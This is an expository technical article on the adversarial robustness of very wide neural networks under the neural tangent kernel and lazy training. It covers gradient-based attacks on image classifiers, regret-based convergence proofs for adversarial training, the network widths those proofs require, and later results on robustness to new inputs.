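# Adversarial robustness under the neural tangent kernel and lazy training

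## Wide networks, the neural tangent kernel and adversarial examples

A classifier is adversarially robust if it keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input by an amount too small to change what the input shows. Ordinary neural networks mostly lack this robustness. An image classifier that does well on unaltered photographs can fail on nearly all of them after pixel changes that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have found training methods that help, but they have no general mathematical account of why networks are so fragile or how much robustness a given method will provide.

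A network is a complicated function of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the effects of training are hard to analyze mathematically. Very wide networks are easier to analyze. If each hidden layer has enough neurons and the output has a suitable scale, training moves each weight so little that the network behaves like a kernel method, an older and simpler kind of predictor that scores a new input by its similarity to the training examples. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) identified this similarity measure. Mathematicians can prove a great deal about kernel methods, but it is less obvious which of those proofs still hold when an adversary may alter the inputs. The answer depends on some definitions.

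The width m is the number of hidden neurons per layer, the input dimension d is the number of input coordinates, and the sample size n is the number of training examples.

### Many small movements

A two-layer ReLU network is enough to show the mechanism. It takes an input x with d coordinates, passes it through m hidden neurons and adds up the results:

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σⱼ bⱼ · max(aⱼ·x, 0), with j running from 1 to m.

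Neuron j has a vector aⱼ of d input weights and one output weight bⱼ. The function max(s, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The two classes are labeled y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class.

Suppose all starting weights are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The m terms of the sum then have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a total of size about √m. The factor 1/√m scales this to a constant size at any width.

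Gradient descent moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For an input x of length one, the slope of f(x) with respect to aⱼ is bⱼx/√m if the neuron is active (aⱼ·x is positive) and zero otherwise. A step of constant size therefore moves aⱼ by about 1/√m. The output scaling adds another factor of 1/√m, so this movement changes f(x) by about 1/m. The m changes add up to a constant because each neuron moves along its own slope, which gives all the changes the same sign. Random movements of the same length would mostly cancel and change f(x) by only about 1/√m.

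When m = 10,000, each vector aⱼ starts with a length of about √d and moves by roughly 0.01 during training. Each move changes the output by roughly 0.0001, and together they change it by about 1. Fewer than one neuron in a hundred switches between active and inactive at x, because switching requires aⱼ·x to have started within about 0.01 of zero. The slopes therefore barely change during training.

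Jacot and colleagues note that in deeper networks, too, the change in each hidden neuron shrinks with width while the collective change stays significant. Whether such a network has "learned features" depends partly on the definition. In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found in experiments that the changes in the last hidden layer, combined into one vector, do not vanish with width, and they object to the usual claim that these networks learn no features at all. Their measurement agrees with the arithmetic above, since m changes of size 1/√m have a combined length of about 1. But the whole vector of hidden activations has a length of about √m, so the relative change still goes to zero. If feature learning means that the hidden representation changes substantially, and the network's kernel with it, then this network does not learn features.

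### The linearized network and its kernel

When slopes hardly change, a first-order expansion in the weights is accurate throughout training. Write w for the list of all weights and w₀ for their starting values. The linearized network is

f_lin(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀),

where ∇ collects the slopes with respect to the weights. This function is linear in w. It is still curved in x, which matters here because the adversary changes x and leaves w alone.

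The kernel comes out of one line of calculus. Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors on the training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and let the steps of gradient descent become infinitely small, at learning rate η. The weights then move at the rate −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ). To see how fast the output at some input x changes, multiply by the slopes at x:

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

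K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. An error on training example i changes the output at x in proportion to K(x, xᵢ). The equation is exact for any differentiable network if K uses the slopes at the current weights. This version of K is called the empirical NTK, and it generally changes during training.

Jacot and colleagues proved two things about it under the scaling above. As the width grows, the kernel at the random start converges to a fixed function that depends only on the architecture and the variance of the starting weights. And it stays there during training. Their proof of the second part assumes a smooth activation function, which ReLU is not, and lets the layers grow to infinity one after another. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, removed both restrictions and gave bounds for finite widths. For the two-layer ReLU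 network the limit even has a short formula, which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, write out. For two inputs of length one at an angle φ it reduces to

K = [2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ] / 2π.

The value is 1 for identical inputs, about 0.16 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.

### The predictor at time t

With K fixed, the differential equation is linear and has an explicit solution. Let X stand for the n training inputs and Y for their labels, so that K(X,X) is the n-by-n table of kernel values between training inputs and K(x,X) is the row of n values between x and each of them. In the form that Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derive, the output after training time t is

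f_t(x) = f₀(x) + K(x,X) · K(X,X)⁻¹ · [I − exp(−ηt K(X,X))] · (Y − f₀(X)).

On the right, Y − f₀(X) is what the network still has to learn. It is the labels minus the output of f₀, the function the network computes at its random starting weights. The bracket gives the part learned by time t. Along an eigenvector of K(X,X) with eigenvalue λ, the learned share is 1 − exp(−ηtλ), so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first and may take very long to learn those with small ones. On 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, Jacot and colleagues computed leading eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the network fits the first pattern (nearly a constant function) about forty times as fast as the second.

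The inverse K(X,X)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between training inputs. Without it, two nearly identical inputs would count double. Finally, K(x,X), the only factor in the product that depends on x, carries the result from the training inputs to x.

As t grows, the bracketed term tends to the identity, and in the limit the predictor fits every label exactly. If f₀ is zero everywhere, this limit is the minimum-norm interpolant, the function with the smallest kernel norm that fits all the labels.

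The initial output f₀ probably matters for robustness. Training cancels f₀ at the training inputs, but elsewhere a random remainder survives, and an attacker can use its slopes. Theorists have several ways to remove or shrink f₀. Arora and colleagues multiply the output by a small constant. Others use mirrored initialization, which subtracts one copy of the network from another with identical starting weights, so that the output starts at exactly zero. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, analysed training without such methods. Starting from f₀ has the same effect on the error as starting from zero and learning the target minus f₀, and f₀ is a very rough function. Even for a smooth target, the error on clean inputs then falls no faster than n to the power −3/(d + 3). For images with 784 pixels, ten times as much data would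 lower that bound by about one per cent. Real networks start from ordinary random weights and do far better than this, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the kernel theory is incomplete.

### Laziness is a matter of scale

In lazy training, the network stays close to its linearized version. Chizat and colleagues argue that the scale of the network's output, rather than its width, causes this behavior, and that width matters because a common choice of scaling links it to the output scale.

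Their criterion has a simple derivation. Suppose the outputs must move a distance D to reach the labels, the slope with respect to the weights is S, and the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is C. The weights must then move by about D/S, which changes the slope by about C·D/S, or C·D/S² as a fraction of the slope. Training is lazy when this fraction is small. If the initial output is zero, multiplying the model by a constant α leaves D the same but multiplies C by α and S² by α², so the fraction falls as 1/α. Almost any smooth model therefore becomes lazy if α is large enough, at any width. One of their illustrations uses only 20 neurons, and larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger α. When the starting weights are small, the neurons turn towards the directions that generated the data, but when they are large, the neurons barely move and the network still fits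 all 15 training points.

For a two-layer network of width m with a factor α(m) in front of the sum, the same number is at most of the order of 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). With α(m) = 1/√m, both terms go to zero as m grows, so wide networks become lazy. With α(m) = 1/m, the mean-field scaling, the second term stays constant. Moving every neuron by s then changes the output by s/m per neuron, or s in total. Each neuron therefore has to move a constant distance to change the output by a constant amount, so the network learns features however wide it is.

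Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the contrast to deep networks by classifying a broad family of scalings into those with a kernel limit and those with feature learning. They also proposed the maximal update parametrization (μP), under which every layer learns features in the limit. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) explains that μP is maximal because a larger multiplier on any layer would make the hidden values or their updates grow without bound as width increases. With one hidden layer, μP coincides with the mean-field scaling. A tutorial, *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (2024), places the two regimes at the ends of a single scale of "richness". Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, also vary the output scale to move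 between the two regimes, but they find several distinct kinds of feature learning as they do so and think the two-way split is too coarse.

A theorem about infinitely wide networks usually assumes a particular scaling, and its conclusions about robustness may not hold under another.

Lazy training lowers accuracy on clean inputs, although by how much is less clear. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two common convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Normal training reached 89.7% and 91.0% test accuracy, while lazy training, at an extremely large output scale, reached 61.7% and 56.7%. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on their training data, so much of the gap reflects slow optimization and only part of it a poor kernel. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the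 infinite-width kernel exactly and solving directly for the end point of training. Their best kernel reached 77.4% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 82.9% for the finite network of the same design. Five or six points seems a fairer estimate of the clean accuracy lost by fixing the kernel, at least for simple architectures without the usual training aids, but neither experiment tested adversarial inputs.

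### Attacks, robust loss and robust accuracy

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, define an adversarial example in the standard way, as an input x′ that is close to a correctly classified input x but that the classifier gets wrong. The perturbation radius r is the largest change, in a stated norm, that the adversary may make, and the perturbation ball around x is the set of all inputs within that distance. Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each coordinate change by up to r. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to r.

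How much an adversary can change the output for a given r depends strongly on the norm. Suppose the output has a slope of 0.01 in each of the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. With r = 0.03 in ℓ∞, the adversary can shift every coordinate by 0.03 in the harmful direction and change the output by about 0.92, nearly the whole distance from a label of 1 to the decision boundary. With the same r in ℓ2, the adversary can change the output by less than 0.02.

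The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, is also based on that calculation. The attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to the input and moves each coordinate by r in the direction of its sign. No attack does better on a function that is linear in x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is usually stronger on a curved function. It takes many small steps that raise the loss, recomputes the slope after each one, and returns to the nearest point of the perturbation ball whenever a step leaves it.

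For a kernel predictor with zero initial output, the one-step attack has an explicit form. Only K(x,X) depends on x, so the gradient of f_t with respect to x is the gradient of that row times factors that depend only on the training data. An attacker who knows the architecture and the training set can therefore compute the perturbation without training the network. Tsilivis and Kempe describe this as a training-free attack and show that it also works against the corresponding wide networks.

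Adversarial training is the most successful defence in practice. At each step it replaces the training inputs by perturbed ones, typically from a PGD attack on the current network, and lowers the loss on those. The quantity it tries to reduce is the robust training loss,

(1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of loss(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

the average over the training examples of the worst loss within the perturbation radius. Robust accuracy is something else: the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every allowed perturbation.

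A network can reach zero robust training loss by fitting the training label throughout the ball of allowed perturbations around each training input. This does not imply robustness around new inputs, just as a perfect fit to the training labels does not imply accuracy on a test set. Many theorems in this area bound only the robust training loss.

Experimenters cannot check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so they report robust accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. A stronger attack might succeed where that one failed, so the reported figure is at best an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. For the same reason, a PGD estimate of the robust training loss is a lower bound on the true loss.

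### When robustness carries over

Let f be a trained network and g its kernel predictor. Suppose that the two differ by at most e at every point of the perturbation ball around x. If g classifies the whole ball correctly with margin above e, meaning that y·g(x′) > e for every x′ in the ball, then

y·f(x′) ≥ y·g(x′) − e > 0

at each of those points, and the network is robust at x too. The argument is symmetric, so f and g can trade places. It also works for attacks: if y·g(x′) < −e at some x′ in the ball, the network misclassifies that x′.

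If the closeness holds around every test input, the network's true robust accuracy is at least the share of test inputs whose margin under g exceeds e throughout the ball, and at most the share whose margin exceeds −e throughout. Both bounds depend only on the kernel. When e is small and few inputs have a worst-case margin near zero, the bounds are close together, so the kernel nearly determines the network's robust accuracy.

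The network and its linearization must be close at every point of the perturbation ball, because two functions can agree on all clean inputs and still differ in robustness. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the second is always zero in natural data, and the label is the sign of the first. Then g(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₁ + 100·x₂ agree on all clean inputs and classify them correctly. But at the input (1, 0), an adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of r = 0.05 can lower g only to 0.95, while it can lower f to −4.05 and change the predicted class. Lee and colleagues found close agreement between wide networks and their linearized versions, even for a residual network on the full CIFAR-10 set, but they compared outputs only on ordinary training and test points, which would not distinguish f from g.

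Many of the theorems have a subtler form of the same limitation. Lee and colleagues prove that the gap between a network and its linearization shrinks as 1/√m for each fixed input. Arora and colleagues prove that, for any given test point of length one, a wide enough ReLU network ends up within a chosen tolerance of the kernel predictor with high probability over the starting weights. Even if such a guarantee holds with probability 99.9% at each fixed point, every ball could still contain a few points where it fails, and their locations would depend on the random weights. An adversary with access to the network searches for these points after the weights are set. Arora and colleagues extend their guarantee to a finite, even exponentially large, set of test points, but a ball contains infinitely many. Covering the whole ball also requires a bound on how fast the gap can change between neighbouring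 points.

The exception is when the attacker computes the perturbation from the limiting kernel alone, so that the perturbation does not depend on the network's random weights. The perturbed input is then fixed relative to those weights, and a pointwise theorem covers it if it meets the theorem's conditions. This makes it easier to prove that a kernel attack also fools the network than to prove that the network inherits the kernel's robustness.

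Stronger theorems exist. Chen and colleagues show that a ReLU network and its kernel predictor stay within any chosen tolerance of each other at all inputs in a bounded domain and at all training times, provided the network is wide enough. This is the guarantee the margin argument needs if the domain contains the perturbation balls, but the theorem gives no rate, and therefore no estimate of the required width. Chizat and colleagues bound the gap to the linearized network over a whole set of inputs as the output scale grows, but they assume the model is smooth in its weights, so their result doesn't directly cover ReLU networks.

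Both results concern networks trained on clean data. Under adversarial training, the inputs change at every step in response to the current network, so K(X,X) is no longer fixed and the closed form above does not apply. The network must also stay near its linearization at points the adversary has yet to choose, so convergence proofs for adversarial training require wider networks. Whether networks of practical size keep their kernel fixed is an empirical question.

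## How adversarial training is proved to converge in very wide networks

A short proof shows that when a very wide network trains on clean data with squared error, its errors on the training inputs all go to zero if the smallest eigenvalue of K(X,X) is positive and the kernel hardly changes. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime* (2025) summarises the theory built on this kind of argument, which shows that wide networks with random starting weights reach zero training error under gradient descent while their weights stay close to their starting values. It also proves exponentially fast convergence for a noisy variant of gradient descent, again on clean data.

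Adversarial training also tends to reach a low loss on its perturbed training inputs, but the clean-data proof does not explain why. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, first tried to explain this for lazy networks. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, extended the analysis to ordinary two-layer ReLU networks. Both proofs replace the eigenvalue argument with one from the theory of repeated games.

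### Why the clean-data proof fails

The clean-data proof needs a fixed kernel matrix K(X,X), but adversarial training keeps changing the inputs. Reducing the errors on one set of perturbed inputs may not reduce them on the next. Adding every point of every perturbation ball to the training set would not help, because neighbouring points have nearly identical rows in the kernel matrix, so its smallest eigenvalue would be practically zero.

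Another idea is to treat the loss after the attack as an ordinary function of the weights and show that training goes downhill on it. Let A(w, xᵢ) be the perturbed input that an attack produces from xᵢ when the network has weights w. The attacked training loss is

L_A(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(A(w, xᵢ); w), yᵢ).

The weights enter this formula twice, once through the network and once through the attack. Gao and colleagues point out that the dependence through the attack can make L_A discontinuous. For example, an attacker might use the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation radius of 0.1 on a one-dimensional input, x = 0, where the loss is 0.9 at −0.1, 0.3 at +0.1, and almost flat around 0. If the slope at 0 is slightly negative, the attacker moves to −0.1, where the loss is 0.9. A tiny change in the weights can make the slope slightly positive, so that the attacker moves to +0.1 instead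 and the attacked loss drops to 0.3. PGD can jump in the same way when a small change in the weights sends it to a different local maximum.

An attacker who always found the true worst point would not cause such jumps, because the maximum of continuous functions over a closed ball is continuous. That maximum would still have kinks wherever the worst point switches from one place to another. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the true worst point for a general network, so a theorem about adversarial training in practice has to allow for imperfect attacks.

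Zhang and colleagues note that each step of adversarial training computes the gradient as if the perturbed inputs did not depend on the weights, so training does not follow the gradient of L_A. The new argument relies on this, although it would be another complication in a proof for clean data.

### A new loss every round

Online learning is the theory of making repeated decisions when an opponent may change the problem each time. In round t the learner commits to weights w_t. The opponent sees them and picks a loss function L_t, and the learner pays L_t(w_t) and then takes a gradient step on L_t. Adversarial training fits this description. The attacker picks perturbed inputs xᵢᵗ, and these determine the loss for the round:

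L_t(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢᵗ; w), yᵢ).

The perturbed inputs are fixed within a round, so L_t depends on w only through the network. Its gradient at w_t is the gradient that adversarial training uses. The attacked loss can still jump between rounds, but this is harmless because the theory allows an opponent to choose any sequence of losses.

The learner cannot hope for a low loss against every opponent. What the theory bounds is the regret: how much more the learner pays in total than some fixed choice w* would have paid against the same sequence of losses. For online gradient descent the bound takes a few lines. Let gₜ be the gradient of L_t at w_t and η the step size. Since w_{t+1} = w_t − ηgₜ,

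‖w_{t+1} − w*‖² = ‖w_t − w*‖² − 2η gₜ·(w_t − w*) + η²‖gₜ‖².

If L_t is convex, it lies above its tangent at w_t, which gives gₜ·(w_t − w*) ≥ L_t(w_t) − L_t(w*). So whenever the learner pays clearly more than w* would have, the step brings the weights closer to w*. This can't go on for long, because the squared distance starts at some value D² and cannot fall below zero. Adding up T rounds, with G as an upper limit on the length of the gradients, gives

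(1/T) Σₜ [L_t(w_t) − L_t(w*)] ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

With step size η = D/(G√T), the right-hand side equals DG/√T. If DG = 1, then 10,000 steps bring the average excess down to at most 0.01.

In the lazy regime, L_t is nearly convex for a neural network, because the usual losses are convex in the network's output and the output is nearly linear in the weights. Suppose the first-order expansion around w_t predicts the output at w* to within e, and the loss changes no faster than the output. Then the tangent inequality fails by at most e, and the average excess grows by no more than that. The expansion has to be this accurate at whatever perturbed inputs the attacker chooses.

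The last step brings in the robust training loss, written L_rob. The attacker chose the inputs xᵢᵗ to hurt w_t, and they may not hurt w* much. But they are allowed perturbations, so L_t(w*) can never exceed L_rob(w*). And L_t(w_t) is just the attacked loss L_A(w_t). The best round is at least as good as the average one, so

min over t of L_A(w_t) ≤ L_rob(w*) + DG/√T + e.

This bound holds for every fixed w* close enough to the starting weights, including the most robust network in that region. The proof does not use the smallest eigenvalue of K(X,X), and it assumes only that the attack stays within the perturbation radius. The tradeoff is that the error falls only as 1/√T instead of exponentially, and the bound is relative to the robust training loss of w*. If every network near the starting weights has a robust training loss of at least 0.5, the bound cannot go below 0.5. Showing that some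 nearby network has a lower loss requires a separate proof.

### Distance from the start and required width

The first theorem of Gao and colleagues covers deep ReLU networks. A fixed random matrix maps the input to m hidden neurons, H trained m by m matrices follow, and a fixed random vector produces the output. All inputs have length one, before and after perturbation. Besides m, d and H, the theorem has two parameters. The tolerance ε is the largest excess over the comparison network that the theorem allows. The radius R limits how far each trained matrix may end up from its starting value. This distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the matrix's entries, can be at most R/√m. By the same measure, the starting matrix has a size of about √(2m), so with R = 1 and m = 10,000 it can change by less than one part in ten thousand.

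To keep the weights in this neighbourhood, the algorithm includes a projection. Whenever a step takes a matrix outside, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed point. The theorem then requires a width of at least the order of

R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, and also at least the order of d².

With high probability, the attacked loss comes within ε of the lowest robust training loss in the neighbourhood at least once in about the first R²H²/ε² steps.

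Most of that width is needed to make the network linear enough. In the proof, the error e is of the order of R^(4/3)·H^(5/2)·√(log m)/m^(1/6), and because of the sixth root, halving it takes 64 times the width. The proof also has to control e at all perturbed inputs. Moving the input from x to x′ has the same effect on everything after the first trained matrix as keeping the input at x and changing that matrix slightly, so earlier bounds on the effect of weight changes also cover changes of input.

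Suppose there are three trained layers, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, and set all the unknown constants to 1. The formula gives 3¹⁶ × 10⁷, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ neurons per layer, and each matrix would have around 2 × 10²⁹ entries. The required width may be even larger. If the constant in the proof's error term is also set to 1, the error term is about 0.33 at that width because of the logarithm, and it reaches 0.1 only near m = 10¹⁸. The number of training steps comes to only 900.

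The theorem shows that adversarial training converges at a sufficient width that grows polynomially in R, H, 1/ε and d. Such widths aren't necessary. Practical networks are many orders of magnitude narrower and still reach low loss on their perturbed training inputs, so the theorem doesn't explain their success.

The second theorem requires a much smaller width, of the order of R⁴/ε². It applies to two-layer networks with mirrored initialization and a smooth activation function, meaning one whose slope changes gradually where ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1. R now limits the total movement of all the hidden weights together, because the network's output is multiplied by 1/√m. With the constants again set to 1, R = 1 and ε = 0.1 give a width of 100, and raising R to 10 gives a million.

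It also needs no projection. The weights start within R of the comparison network w*, and if they left the ball of radius 3R around the start, they would be at least 2R from w*. As long as the attacked loss exceeds that of w* by more than ε, each step brings the weights closer to w*, apart from a slow drift that the proof bounds. The weights can therefore leave the ball only if the loss came within ε of that of w* at some earlier point, and then the theorem already holds. Gao and colleagues conjecture that deep networks do not need the projection either.

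### Near-linearity at every input

ReLU is harder to analyze because its slope jumps when a neuron switches between active and inactive. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network still stays close to its linearized version, simultaneously for all inputs of length one. They fix one coordinate of the input at 1/2 and drop the initial output from the linearized network. Their scaling differs slightly from the one above. Hidden weights start at a size of about 1/√m, output weights are ±1/m^(1/3), and R is defined so that no neuron's weight vector moves further than R/m^(2/3). Multiplying the number of neurons, the output weight and the movement gives m · m^(−1/3) · R·m^(−2/3) = R, so R is again roughly the most that training can change the output. With labels of ±1, R = 1 is about the smallest useful value.

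Under these conditions, the gap between the two networks is at most of the order of R²/m^(1/6) over all inputs. The exponent comes from counting the neurons whose ReLU switches on or off. Before training, the input to a neuron's ReLU is typically of size 1/√m. A neuron can switch only if this value started within R/m^(2/3) of zero, which has a probability of about R/m^(1/6), so about R·m^(5/6) neurons switch. Each adds an error of at most about R/m, so the total error is at most about R²/m^(1/6).

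With the constant again set to 1, a width of about 10¹² (m^(1/6) = 100) is then sufficient for an error of 0.01 at R = 1, but may not be necessary. Doubling R multiplies this width by 2¹², or 4,096.

So far the count applies to one input that does not depend on the random weights. To cover all inputs, Zhang and colleagues place a grid with spacing 1/m over the input space and require the bound to hold at every grid point. The grid has roughly m^d points, or exp(d log m). If the bound fails at a single point with probability p, it fails somewhere on the grid with probability at most p · exp(d log m). Analyses of clean training had shown only that p is below something like exp(−(log m)²). That is enough for n training inputs, but covering the whole grid requires log m to exceed d. The width m must then be exponential in d, and for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, e^d is about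 10¹³³⁴.

The new proof reduces p to exp(−m^(1/3)), up to a constant in the exponent. The limiting factor is the initial output, which at any one input is a sum of m terms with random signs and has a typical size of 1/m^(1/3). The proof allows it to be as large as 1/m^(1/6), which is m^(1/6) times the typical size, and the chance that such a sum exceeds k times its typical size is about exp(−k²). The total failure probability over the grid is now small once m^(1/3) exceeds d log m, so the width has to grow only a little faster than d³. For CIFAR-10 images, this still requires about 10¹⁵ neurons if the constants are set to 1, more than the 10¹² required by the error term.

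The proof must still cover inputs between the grid points. Moving an input by 1/m changes the network's output very little. The linearized version isn't continuous in the input, because its neurons switch abruptly, but at most about √m of them switch within that distance, and their combined effect is of the order of R/√m.

With this linearization, the regret argument works for ReLU without a projection. For any comparison network in which no neuron has moved further than R/m^(2/3), the attacked loss averaged over about R²/ε² steps exceeds the comparison network's robust training loss by at most ε. The proof requires the width m to be at least on the order of the largest of n⁸, (Rn/ε)^(24/11) and (R²/ε)²⁴.

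| Theorem | Network | Width at ε = 0.1 | Width at ε = 0.01 | Effect of doubling R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, with projection | three trained ReLU layers | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²¹ | × 512 |
| Gao and colleagues, without projection | two-layer, smooth activation | 100 | 10,000 | × 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues, without projection | two-layer ReLU, up to 1,000 examples | 10²⁴ | 10⁴⁸ | × 3 × 10¹⁴ |

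All entries assume R = 1 and constants of 1, and leave out the conditions on d.

The power of 24 is probably an artefact of the proof. Without a projection to keep the weights near their starting values, the proof bounds their movement by adding up the lengths of all the steps, as if they pointed in the same direction. This gives a total movement per neuron of up to R²/(ε·m^(2/3)), while another part of the proof requires the movement to stay below 1/m^(5/8). The exponents 2/3 and 5/8 differ by only 1/24, so m^(1/24) must exceed R²/ε, which means the width m must exceed (R²/ε)^24. A tighter bound on the movement might well allow a far smaller width.

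### Other attacks and new inputs

Both papers bound the loss under whatever attack is used in training. The definition of Gao and colleagues even includes an attack that leaves every input unchanged, in which case the theorem describes clean training and has no bearing on robustness. If the model is trained against PGD with 10 steps, the theorem bounds the loss under that attack, but a better attack might still find a high loss at the same training inputs. The result bounds the robust training loss itself only if the attack always finds the worst point. Gao and colleagues list this as an open problem. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) says that the earlier proofs assume access to optimal attacks, which isn't quite right, because they also work for weak attacks, though with a correspondingly weak guarantee.

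The theorems also concern the best or average round, not the last. Getting the network they describe requires tracking the attacked loss and saving the weights from the best round.

More seriously, neither theorem bounds robust accuracy, because the comparison covers only the n training inputs. In practice, robust training loss can fall without robust test accuracy improving. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) cites an early CIFAR-10 experiment in which a wide residual network with standard training classified 95% of clean test images correctly, while one with adversarial training classified only 46% correctly under a PGD attack that could change each coordinate by up to 8/255. The paper also describes robust overfitting, where the error on perturbed training inputs keeps falling while the error on perturbed test inputs rises quickly.

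### Later theorems, inside and outside the lazy regime

Li and Telgarsky stay in the lazy regime and bound the robust loss on new inputs. They use a two-layer ReLU network whose output is multiplied by a small adjustable factor. They stop training once the weights have moved a preset distance, and keep the network with the lowest robust training loss up to that point. They again compare it with an arbitrary reference network near initialization. This comparison lets them handle noisy labels and overlapping perturbation balls, where even the best possible classifier has a high robust loss and so the loss cannot be proved to go to zero. As n grows, the robust logistic loss on new inputs converges to the lowest value any function can attain.

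This result depends on a compromise over width. The linearization error falls as 1/m^(1/6), where m is the width, so the network should be wide. But the bound on the difference between training and test loss contains a term that grows as √(rm/n), where r is the ℓ2 perturbation radius and n is the number of training examples, so the network should not be too wide for its data. The proof therefore lets m grow as √n. The √(rm/n) term vanishes at r = 0, so in this analysis extra width does harm only when there is an adversary. The paper leaves open whether this reflects real networks or only the proof, and notes that wider networks have often been more robust in experiments.

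Like the earlier theorems, this one is useful only at sizes far beyond those used in practice. With a million training images of CIFAR-10 size, and with all constants, logarithms and the complexity of the target set to 1, the bounds on the generalization and linearization errors are about 3 and 10, whereas a network that always outputs zero has a logistic loss of 0.69. The theorem also assumes an optimal attack at every training step and does not establish whether PGD would suffice. Finally, a nearly optimal robust logistic loss ensures nearly optimal robust accuracy only if the decision threshold can be moved away from zero. Even with the best threshold, an excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess robust error of up to 12 percentage points.

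*On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (2020) also proves a result about new inputs, for a lazy two-layer network. The network's starting weights shrink towards zero as its width grows, and its adversarial risk converges to the same minimum as for linear regression. The proof works because such a network trains almost like a linear one, so we can probably learn little from it about networks that need their nonlinearity.

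Mianjy and Arora prove convergence outside the lazy regime, for two-layer networks of any width with any bounded starting weights. Each training step uses a fresh example, so the bound applies directly to new inputs. They use leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope where ReLU has none, and assume that a straight boundary separates the two classes with a margin γ larger than the perturbation radius r. Every step then increases the network's alignment with the separating direction, as in the classical proof for the perceptron. The number of steps grows as 1/((γ − r)²ε²), where ε is now the robust error on new inputs, counting only attacks that push the output past the boundary by a small margin.

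They also prove that the PGD attack itself succeeds, which the lazy-regime papers do not attempt. The proof changes the loss that the attacker maximizes. If z is the network's output times the correct label, the usual loss log(1 + e^(−z)) is almost flat when z is large, so an attacker who starts from a confidently correct answer makes little progress. They use −log(1 + e^z) instead, which is steep there. Both losses fall as z rises, so the worst input is the same under either. The theorem is limited by its assumption about the data, since they acknowledge that nobody needs a neural network to robustly separate classes that satisfy it.

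Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, allow noisy labels. Their inputs come from two clusters centred at μ and −μ, and their starting weights are so small that the first training step dominates them, which takes the network out of the lazy regime. Under an exact ℓ2 attack, the robust training loss goes to zero, even on examples with wrong labels. If the perturbation radius is small enough relative to the length of μ, the robust test error still comes close to the share of wrong labels, which is about the best any classifier could do. In their experiments with 100 training examples, a width of 1,000 and 10% wrong labels, the robust test error settled near 0.1. The theorem requires the input dimension d to be larger than roughly n², where n is the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition, with 50,000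 training images of 3,072 coordinates each, which may be why robust overfitting appears there and not in the theorem.

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, also work outside the lazy regime, with a narrow convolutional network whose robustness comes from the features it learns. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies a network with only two hidden neurons, trained by ordinary gradient descent on clean data. It proves that the network's robustness margin converges slowly, and argues, without proof, that larger networks are unlikely to be faster because they can contain the small one. The regret bounds for wide networks do not contradict this argument, since a network can come within ε of the best nearby robust loss in a few hundred steps and still take very long to reach its final margin.

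## When a robust network exists close to the random starting weights

The regret bound guarantees a low training loss under attack only if some network near the random starting weights correctly classifies every point in the perturbation ball around each training example. In some settings, theorists have proved that no network in that region is robust. In others, Gao and colleagues use an assumption about the kernel to show that a robust network exists, while Zhang and colleagues construct one.

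### Assuming a robust function

Every kernel K has a space of functions made up of all weighted sums of K(x, z) over points z and the limits of such sums. For the NTK, the norm of a function in this space is how far the weights of an infinitely wide linearized network must move to produce it. Gao and colleagues assume (Assumption 5.2) that, for every tolerance ε, the space contains a function that stays within ε of the correct label at every point of every training example's perturbation ball.

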